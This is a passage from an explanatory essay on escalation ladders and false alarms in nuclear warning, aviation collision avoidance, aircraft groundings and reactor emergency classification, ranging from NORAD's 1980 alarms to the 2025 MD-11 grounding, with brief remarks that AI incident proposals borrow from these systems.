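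After June, NORAD gave its staff a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which they had previously been unable to see. It also added error checks to its messages and built a test centre away from the mountain. SAC changed its lowest rung. Its duty officer used to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data first. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), adds that SAC would wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning, or until data came directly from the sensors. The change leaves the bombers slightly less time to escape but causes fewer false starts.

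Bowsher (1985), the head of the audit office, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the repairs cost more than $16 million and that false events "have not stopped". The command posts' computers still processed data differently, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same information.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known Soviet false alarm went no further than the first officer who had to judge it. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre south of Moscow for a new satellite warning system when the system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Procedure required him to report an attack to his superiors.

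After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The radars could not have detected a real missile until several minutes later, so he had to wait to find out whether he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

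The alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad. It is uncertain how far up a report of an attack would have gone, because other officers would have made their own checks. But Petrov later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. Both he and the Pentagon's duty officer in October 1979 stopped the escalation by departing from procedure, partly because no second sensor had confirmed an attack.

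The alarm of 25 January 1995 went higher up the chain of command, to President Boris Yeltsin. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets there, and to a Russian radar crew its track resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a bigger attack. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device through which he could authorise a launch, for the first time. After several minutes, the radar crews could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

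By Yeltsin's account, this was the top rung, which the Americans had never reached. But some specialists doubt that the briefcase played a real part in the decision. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding more checks alone cannot make such a system safe. Each new safeguard makes the system more complicated, so its parts can interact in unforeseen ways. A backup can share a fault with the part it backs up, and people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking. After a failure, officials tend to blame a chip or a tape rather than the design. According to Burr's summary, Sagan thought officials had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

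The June 1980 alarms fit this argument well. As a safeguard, NORAD sent the other posts a constant stream of messages so that they would know at once if a line failed. These messages used the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, which turned a line test into a report of an attack. Without the line test, the chip would have had no zeros to corrupt. After June, NORAD gave the test message a different format.

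Sagan also found a false warning from the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force had hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to fill a gap in its coverage. On 28 October 1962, with SAC at DEFCON 2, the radar's operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such a launch just as a satellite came into view. NORAD learned of the mistake only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

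Defenders of the system reply that the checks worked every time. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had assessed the false data correctly and taken only reversible steps. A writer for the defence website Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and points out that no missile attack conference has ever met. But Bowsher told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

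A run of successes this short proves little by itself. If one possible threat in 100 would wrongly reach the top rung, there would still be a 23% chance that none of the senators' 147 cases did. At the 1979 rate of possible threats, though, such an error would happen about every 15 months. An error rate that high is implausible, because there has been no such conference in the decades since. But that record can't show how the checks would perform in a crisis, because most of the alarms came in calmer times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that operators were sceptical in November 1979 partly because tensions were low. Sagan worried that in a worse year, or during a Soviet missile test, the same data might have led officers to launch the bombers. Bruce Blair, a researcher on nuclear command, added that the Pentagon had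 been weakening one safeguard since the late 1970s by planning to launch its missiles before the enemy's had landed, which leaves less time for confirmation.

The defenders are right that officers on the lower rungs caught the false alarms, usually within minutes. Sagan's argument is stronger as a warning about what to add to such a system. Data sent directly from the sensors to the command posts exposed the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. But the line-test messages, which went through the same equipment as real warnings, led to all three false alarms of May and June 1980.

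The record also doesn't test whether the system would miss a real attack, because none has occurred. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts on 3 June and wondered whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack while still looking for the source of the false data. After the alarm of November 1979, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

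### When one side's alert alarms the other

If one side's bomber crews start their engines, the enemy may see this and ready its own bombers, which the first side can take as new evidence that its alarm was real. Both governments could follow their own ladders correctly and still end up near the top. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether such a "chain reaction" was possible. An official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

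From 1979, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN, which drew on military, political and economic indicators, to estimate the risk of an American surprise attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare, Part II*, found at least four features that earlier exercises had lacked, so an observer could not assume it was routine. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how frightened Soviet leaders had been. Jones (2013) reports in *The 1983 War Scare, Part III* that President Reagan concluded "maybe they are scared of us".

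Rivals can reduce this danger by explaining themselves quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline. It linked Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, because written messages are easier to translate accurately and leave time to think. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. A protocol of September 1976 updated the 1971 revision of the hotline agreement. The protocol apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

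The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which the two governments agreed on in September 1987 and opened in 1988, handle more routine matters than the hotline. Their staff exchange notices around the clock, for example about planned missile tests, so that a radar crew on the other side will know what it is seeing. The centres are meant to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that leaders could use the hotline to correct.

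Neither helps if the office that receives a message doesn't pass it on, as happened with Norway's notice in 1995. Both sides must also want to reassure each other. Five days after the false alarm of November 1979, Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials argued about the reply for weeks. On 4 December a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the embassy later answered that Moscow's concern had been natural.

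### Hawaii's missing way down

On the morning of 13 January 2018, during a period of tension over North Korea's missiles, Hawaii's emergency agency held an unannounced drill at a shift change. A supervisor played a recorded warning that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer later said he had believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm. Phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and an instruction to seek shelter immediately.

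Within a few minutes, the military command for the Pacific confirmed to the agency's staff that there was no missile. But the staff had a ready-made message only for an attack, not for a false alarm. They cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not notify the people who had already received it. Corrections on social media began at about 8:20. Staff still had to agree on how to reach everyone's phones, check with the federal emergency agency that they could use the alert system for a correction, and write the text. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

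During those 38 minutes, people hid in bathtubs, put their children into storm drains and said goodbye to their families. A single person had been able to send the warning, but correcting it took several people and a message that nobody had written. Afterwards, the agency required two people to send any alert and added a command for sending a correction within seconds.

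## Cockpit warnings and grounded fleets, 1974 to 2025

When two airliners are on course to collide, their crews have less than a minute to act. That is too little time to confer, so aviation's fastest escalation ladder runs on a computer in the cockpit. Manufacturers and regulators use a second, much slower ladder for faults in the aircraft themselves, and its steps can be years apart.

### Two warnings in under a minute

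The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by sending radio queries to their transponders, which also reply to air traffic control radar. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the basic design in 1981. After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made the system compulsory. Airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it in American airspace by the end of 1993.

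An FAA booklet describes two rungs in TCAS II, the version on airliners. On the lower rung, the traffic advisory, a recorded voice says "Traffic, traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to move, but they must not leave their assigned path because of this advisory alone. The upper rung, the resolution advisory, is an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The pilot should switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down.

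Each rung is triggered by the estimated time until the two aircraft meet, which engineers call tau. The computer calculates it by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a nautical mile every four seconds. At high altitude, they get a traffic advisory 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. The time thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes.

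| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

The computer also checks height, so an aircraft that will pass far above or below sets off neither warning. Two aircraft closing at a few knots can get very close while tau, the calculated time to collision, is still long, so the designers added a minimum distance. For a resolution advisory, it ranges from 0.2 nautical miles at low altitude to 1.1 at high altitude.

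The rest of the ladder is just as definite. The crew tell the controller about the manoeuvre as soon as they can, and the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft clear of others. When the danger has passed, the recorded voice says "Clear of conflict" and the crew return to their assigned path. The controller becomes responsible again once the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude or has regained normal spacing.

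### Late warnings and nuisance warnings

A longer threshold gives pilots more time but also triggers more warnings about aircraft that were never going to collide. Near an airport, controllers may keep aircraft as little as three miles apart. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots there would get a resolution advisory at 2.9 miles with the high-altitude threshold of 35 seconds, which is almost normal spacing. With the 15-second threshold, they would get it at 1.25 miles. At high altitude, jets fly faster and farther apart, so an early warning is more useful and less likely to be a nuisance.

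Close to the ground, an avoidance manoeuvre can be more dangerous than the other aircraft, so TCAS stops issuing instructions to descend when the plane is below about 1,100 feet and stops issuing any resolution advisories below about 1,000.

The designers worried about nuisance warnings from the start. Collision alarms built in the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have sounded too often in busy airspace and lost the crews' trust. The designers of TCAS ran millions of simulated encounters to find a better compromise, but problems still appeared in service. Radar studies had suggested that crews could resolve 90% of conflicts by moving less than 300 feet up or down. In practice, crews often moved much further, which disrupted the controllers' plans for other traffic.

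Engineers revised the software repeatedly. The 1993 version reduced nuisance warnings at low altitude and when an aircraft was levelling off. The next version, approved in 1997, added a filter that cancels a resolution advisory if the other aircraft will pass far enough to the side. That version also addressed a common false alarm, in which a jet climbs quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft and, for a few seconds, appears to be about to hit it. The computer on the level aircraft can wait a little longer in case the climbing jet levels off.

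Pilots could prevent many of these alarms by climbing more slowly over the last 1,000 feet, as official guidance recommends. According to the FAA booklet, most pilots don't do this, partly because airlines are reluctant to interfere with the autopilot's fuel-efficient climb.

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause some new ones. Sagan's worry about safeguards that cause accidents therefore applies to TCAS, but engineers could estimate both the harm and the benefit, and the benefit was far larger. The estimate depended on pilots responding to TCAS as its designers expected.

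### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 from Moscow were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed, and published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

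| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the pilot obeys | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew are starting to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice | |
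| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the descent continues |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot objected again when TCAS issued a second instruction to climb. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

When two parties have to move in opposite directions, it matters most that they use the same rule. Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. Instead, they followed TCAS, as their training required, and descended into the other aircraft.

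The BFU found that international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. A similar conflict had already caused a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when a crew also manoeuvred against a resolution advisory. Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision.

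The controller was in a poor position to catch the mistake. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years on quiet nights, so he was working alone at two screens. He was paying more attention to a third aircraft. Technicians had put the radar in a reduced mode without a visual collision warning, and he did not know the warning was missing. The main telephone lines were also out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

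Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if the controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. That became the international rule, with one general exception for manoeuvres that would themselves endanger the aircraft. American guidance also lets a crew avoid the other aircraft by sight if they have definitely identified it, but a crew that does not respond to the advisory takes over responsibility for keeping clear.

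Putting the computer above the controller in those last seconds made sense because TCAS measures the other aircraft's position about once a second, while the BFU had to recommend that Swiss radar screens refresh at least every eight seconds. The two aircraft's computers also coordinate with each other, whereas most controllers can't know about a resolution advisory unless a pilot reports it. The rule applies only to resolution advisories, at the top of the ladder, and the controller's instruction still stands during a traffic advisory.

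Engineers also changed the software. The version published in 2008 can reverse an instruction in more situations, including when two aircraft descend together. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by moving the wrong way.

### From a service letter to a grounding

The slower ladder starts with the manufacturer. When Boeing or Airbus learns of a fault, it can send airlines a service letter or bulletin that recommends an inspection or repair, and the airlines usually decide whether to do it. The next rung is an airworthiness directive, a legal order from the regulator to do the work within a set time. The FAA normally asks for public comments first, but an emergency directive takes effect as soon as an owner receives it. The top rung is a grounding, which prohibits flight until owners have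 met the regulator's conditions. Officials decide whether to move a fault up this ladder based on engineers' estimates of how often it will occur and how bad the result would be, rather than on any single measured value.

The DC-10 cargo door failures were an early example of the danger of recommending a safety fix without ordering it. In June 1972, a cargo door on an American Airlines DC-10 burst open in flight over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. FAA staff prepared a directive, but the agency's head agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to rely on service bulletins instead. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the modifications failed near Paris, and 346 people died. The FAA then made the modifications compulsory.

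The FAA issued an order on the Boeing 737 MAX, but it was too weak. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. Flight software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should recover, while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

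Grounding was a less obvious choice than it sounds, because the estimate covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. Fewer than 400 were flying, and officials expected the new software within months. By rough arithmetic, the estimate implies only about a 3% chance of another crash in that time. Its weak point was the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault. If one crew in five had failed to, the chance of another crash before the fix would have been close to even.

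The second crash came on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down soon after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day because both crashed aircraft were new and had gone down in the same phase of flight. Indonesia also grounded it that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, Canada and then the United States grounded the aircraft, after refined satellite data showed that the two flight paths were similar and evidence from the wreckage suggested the same fault.

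The FAA had wanted evidence of a common cause, while China acted on a resemblance between two accidents. The resemblance was already strong evidence, because two planes from such a small fleet had crashed in under five months and a known fault could explain both crashes. Waiting two more days for better data did no harm this time, but passengers who flew during those days faced a risk that other regulators had judged too high.

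To fly again, the aircraft needed software that compared two sensors, acted only once for each event and could not overpower the pilots. Crews also had to train in a simulator. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar panels the next day, before anyone knew the cause. Investigators later found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Grounding the aircraft quickly makes sense under the cost-loss rule, because the FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, while another blowout at a higher altitude could have killed many people. The FAA studied results from the first 40 inspections before it approved the full procedure on 24 January, and flights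 resumed two days later.

### The MD-11 and its bearing

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, tore off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Four days later, the FAA grounded all MD-11s. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10, and on 14 November the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons.

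The cause was still under investigation when the FAA issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). The order affected 167 aircraft registered in the United States, and the FAA had no reliable estimate of the cost of inspections and repairs. Aircraft could fly again once their owners had inspected and repaired them using a method the FAA had approved. This was a stand-down rule, but nobody could meet it until engineers had worked out a method.

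Inspections soon supported the grounding. According to AJC's *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded* (2026), investigators reported similar flaws in three other UPS aircraft and a DC-10. The FAA had extended the grounding to the DC-10 because its design was similar, and that extension caught at least one aircraft with the flaw.

The lower rungs had failed years before the crash. FlightGlobal's *Boeing flagged MD-11 pylon bearing concerns years before UPS crash* describes a 2011 service letter in which Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, told airlines about four failures of an engine-mount bearing on three aircraft. Boeing recommended checking the bearing during a visual inspection that airlines typically carried out every 60 months and replacing it with a modified one, though airlines could keep fitting the old design. It had judged that a failure "would not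 result in a safety of flight condition". A UPS manager later testified that such letters had made the problem sound "almost benign", and UPS never required the more detailed inspections. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that Boeing and FAA officials have admitted they misunderstood the risk, not realising that a broken bearing could cause the lugs that hold the engine to the wing to break too.

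Investigators found ten earlier fractures, only four of which airlines had reported to the FAA. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds* gives the FAA's explanation for not acting on those four. The agency gets more than 20,000 reports a year about problems on Boeing aircraft. Smoke in a cockpit, which happens about 100 times a year, would lead staff to look for a trend, but four fractures in 14 years would not.

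Even all ten reports would probably not have changed this, since ten in 15 years is far below 100 a year. A trigger that counts reports works for common faults, but when a rare fault can bring down an aircraft, somebody has to notice how bad a single failure could be. Boeing's reassuring judgement discouraged everyone else from checking.

In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Airlines had to replace the bearing and inspect the engine mounts more often, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes* (2026). Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx also gave its pilots refresher training.

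People disagreed about whether the six-month grounding was too long or too short. McGarvey (2026), a Kentucky congressman, had urged the FAA to ground the type permanently, while Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, was surprised that the repair took so long when investigators had quickly identified the main concerns. FedEx had estimated that the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. UPS retired its MD-11s rather than return them to service. FedEx plans to retire its own by 2032 and has ordered 16 Boeing cargo jets, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

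| | 737 MAX | 737-9 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the US grounding | Two crashes, 346 deaths | A panel blew out, no deaths | One crash, 15 deaths |
| Time from first accident to US grounding | Four and a half months | One day | Four days |
| Evidence at the time | A known software fault, two similar flight paths, wreckage | A missing panel, cause unknown | A detached engine, cause unknown |
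| Conditions for flying again | New software and simulator training | Inspection, and repair where needed | New bearing and more inspections |
| Length of the grounding | 20 months | About three weeks | Six months |

Since 2019 the FAA has grounded aircraft sooner and on less evidence about the cause. In March 2019 it at first let flights continue because no link had been proven, but in both later cases it stopped flights because the cause was unknown. Three cases are too few to show a change of policy, particularly because a missing panel and a detached engine are more obviously mechanical than a software fault.

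### The ash cloud of April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and block the airflow. A British Airways Boeing 747 over Java in 1982 and a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989 both flew into ash and lost power in all four engines. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. Under international guidance, pilots were to avoid ash at any concentration, and engine makers had not agreed on a safe limit. This approach worked when aircraft could fly around a plume.

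The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted explosively on 14 April 2010, and the wind carried its ash into some of the world's busiest airspace. Forecasters used a computer model to map where there might be ash, and authorities closed airspace across much of Europe. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in eight days, disrupting travel for about 10 million people. The airlines' trade association estimated their lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

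Under the cost-loss rule, a ban on flying through any ash sets the threshold at zero, which is right only if cancelling a flight costs nothing. Near an erupting volcano a detour costs little, so the error did not matter much. When the ban covered a continent, the cost of cancelling flights (C) was far higher, while the danger at the thin edge of the cloud was much lower. The ban also left officials with no intermediate step between normal flying and closed airspace, and no way to reopen while any ash remained.

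They had to write the missing rungs during the emergency. Airlines flew test flights and reported no damage, though a few undamaged aircraft could not show that thousands of flights would be safe. European transport ministers agreed on 19 April to divide the airspace into zones, and the next day Britain introduced a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, which engine makers had accepted. In May the British regulator added another band. The limits then looked like this:

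| Ash per cubic metre of air | What airlines could do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 milligrams | Fly normally |
| 0.2–2 milligrams | Fly, with extra precautions such as inspections for ash damage |
| 2–4 milligrams | Fly for a limited time, if the manufacturers agreed |
| Above 4 milligrams | Not fly |

The first closures were defensible. Tests by chemists in Iceland and Denmark later showed that the ash particles were hard and sharp enough to endanger aircraft, and on the first day nobody had a tested limit to use instead of zero. Keeping the limit at zero for days over places with little ash was an overreaction, and it resulted from a failure to agree on a tolerable concentration in the years before the eruption. Regulators and manufacturers could have done so, since they agreed on one within a week once thousands of aircraft were grounded. The new limits still relied on uncertain forecasts of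 ash concentration, so the decision to close airspace remained inexact.

### Near misses and blame

The lower rungs of any escalation ladder depend on people reporting things that went slightly wrong, often through their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 bound for Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

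The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Proposals for reporting AI near misses often use the ASRS as a model.

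A report can lead directly to a low-rung response. When NASA's analysts spot a hazard such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They can also search all the reports for similar cases. TCAS improved in much the same way in the 1990s, when pilots and controllers in the United States and Europe reported individual warnings, and engineers compared these reports with radar data and used them to revise the software.

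Fear of punishment can also slow people down in an emergency. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists "fear of later FAA scrutiny" among the reasons a crew might hesitate to follow a resolution advisory. A pilot who expects an inquiry after every departure from a controller's instructions has a reason to wait, but has only five seconds to start responding.

Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because some people report more readily than others and a well-publicised hazard attracts more reports. They also don't help if the people who read them misjudge the danger, as happened with the MD-11's bearing.

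Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, applies the same principle to formal investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. Investigators can issue recommendations before they finish, so the BFU could propose its rule on TCAS 19 months before it published its report on Überlingen.

The annex does not stop prosecutors from bringing their own cases. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the collision. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the Tupolev had already killed the controller in February 2004, three months before the BFU published its findings on the staffing, radar and telephones.

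## Reactor emergencies since 1979

Pilots get collision warnings directly and can act at once, but people who live miles from a reactor depend on its operators to read the instruments and on a chain of phone calls to tell them if they have to leave home. That chain broke down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. American regulators responded with an escalation ladder that specifies who must call whom, on what evidence and how soon. Some proposals for AI incidents borrow from it.

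### Three days at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. They declared a site emergency just before 7 a.m. and a general emergency half an hour later. When staff phoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, they reached an answering service because the office had not yet opened.

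Two days later, a helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour above the plant. An hour at that level gives a person about four times the dose an American gets from natural sources in a year. By coincidence, NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that gas from a set of storage tanks could produce the same reading on the ground outside the site. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the radiation had not come from the tanks, but NRC officials recommended an evacuation without confirming the reading or finding out whether it was taken on the ground or in the air. The official who phoned the state apparently chose the distance, 10 miles downwind, by himself.

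Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles of the plant to leave, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. He did not order a general evacuation. The advice covered a few thousand people, but a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 left. That morning, the state had told everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and many people probably took the advice for the most vulnerable as a sign that nobody was safe.

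Over the weekend, other NRC officials wrongly feared that hydrogen inside the reactor would explode. Local plans covered only 5 miles, so planners had to prepare hurriedly to evacuate everyone within 20 miles, which meant about 650,000 people and 13 hospitals. Thornburgh lifted his advisory on 9 April. People in the region had received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the main health effect was mental distress, which was worst among people who lived within 5 miles or had preschool children.

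### The four classes

The NRC began a formal review of emergency planning in June 1979 and issued new rules in 1980. The rules required each plant and the authorities around it to plan for two zones. Within about 10 miles of the plant, they had to prepare to shelter or evacuate people, and within about 50 miles, to keep contaminated food and water from the public.

The rules sort emergencies into four classes, or alert levels. The table follows the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. The last column draws on two local guides, the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024) and Wake County's *Classifications of Nuclear Plant Emergencies*.

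| Class | State of the plant | What staff and authorities do | What the public does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline, or there is a security threat | Operators get ready and inform the authorities | Nothing |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or could do so; any release should be far below federal limits | Emergency staff stand by and check radiation if necessary | Nothing |
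| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will; doses outside the site should stay below the limits | Staff open the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation workers go to their posts | Follows any instructions |
| General emergency | The core has serious damage or soon will; doses outside the site could exceed the limits | Authorities begin protective measures they prepared in advance | Shelters or leaves, as instructed |

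The federal limits are doses of 1 to 5 rem (1,000 to 5,000 millirem) over four days, at which the government advises people to take shelter or leave. Practice varies slightly by place. Wake County, North Carolina, sounds its sirens at a site area emergency, while Arizona sounds them only if the public may have to act.

Each plant has a list of triggers, called emergency action levels. The plant's owner agrees on them with state and local authorities, and the NRC approves them. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the triggers to include readings from inside the plant, such as the pressure in the containment building around the reactor, as well as radiation measurements. A plant can therefore reach the top class before any radiation has escaped. At Three Mile Island, officials had tried to infer from a radiation reading what might be happening at the plant.

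Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that a reading has passed a trigger. The NRC forbids them to treat that time as a grace period in which to fix the problem and avoid declaring. After declaring, they have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. If the danger is urgent, those authorities should be able to alert the public within 15 minutes of being notified, so the sirens should sound no more than 45 minutes after the first reading past the trigger. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also requires the plant to notify the NRC immediately after notifying local authorities and within an hour of declaring the emergency.

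The time limit for declaring an emergency came much later than the emergency classes. The NRC added it in *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), three decades after the Three Mile Island accident.

Plant staff choose the emergency class and recommend what the public should do, but state and local authorities decide whether to act on the recommendation, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. The compulsory step therefore falls to the people who have the information. Operators have to declare an emergency even if they think they are about to fix the fault, while the officials who could order thousands of people to evacuate keep some discretion.

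### A loss of cooling, step by step

Suppose a pipe starts to leak in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type. Three barriers keep the radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. NEI (2003) published the industry's method for choosing triggers as an alternative to the government's guidelines. Much of that method depends on how many of these barriers have failed or might fail. The readings below are typical, though each plant sets its own.

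When the leak passes 25 gallons (95 litres) a minute, the shift manager declares an unusual event. The plant notifies the authorities, and people living nearby carry on as usual. Then the crack widens, and the circuit loses so much water that the emergency pumps have to start. One barrier has now failed, so the emergency becomes an alert, and the plant calls in its emergency staff.

Next, the emergency pumps fail. As the water level falls, the temperature above the core passes 700°F (371°C), a sign that the fuel is overheating. With one barrier gone and a second at risk, the manager declares a site area emergency. Teams drive out to measure radiation, and the police and bus drivers who would help with an evacuation go to their posts.

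At 1,200°F (649°C), the cladding is failing. If the staff can't restore cooling within 15 minutes, the melting core may threaten the containment building. Two barriers have failed and the third is at risk, so the manager declares a general emergency. The plant would normally recommend evacuating everyone within 2 miles and people up to 5 miles downwind. The containment may still be intact, so the evacuation can start before the release.

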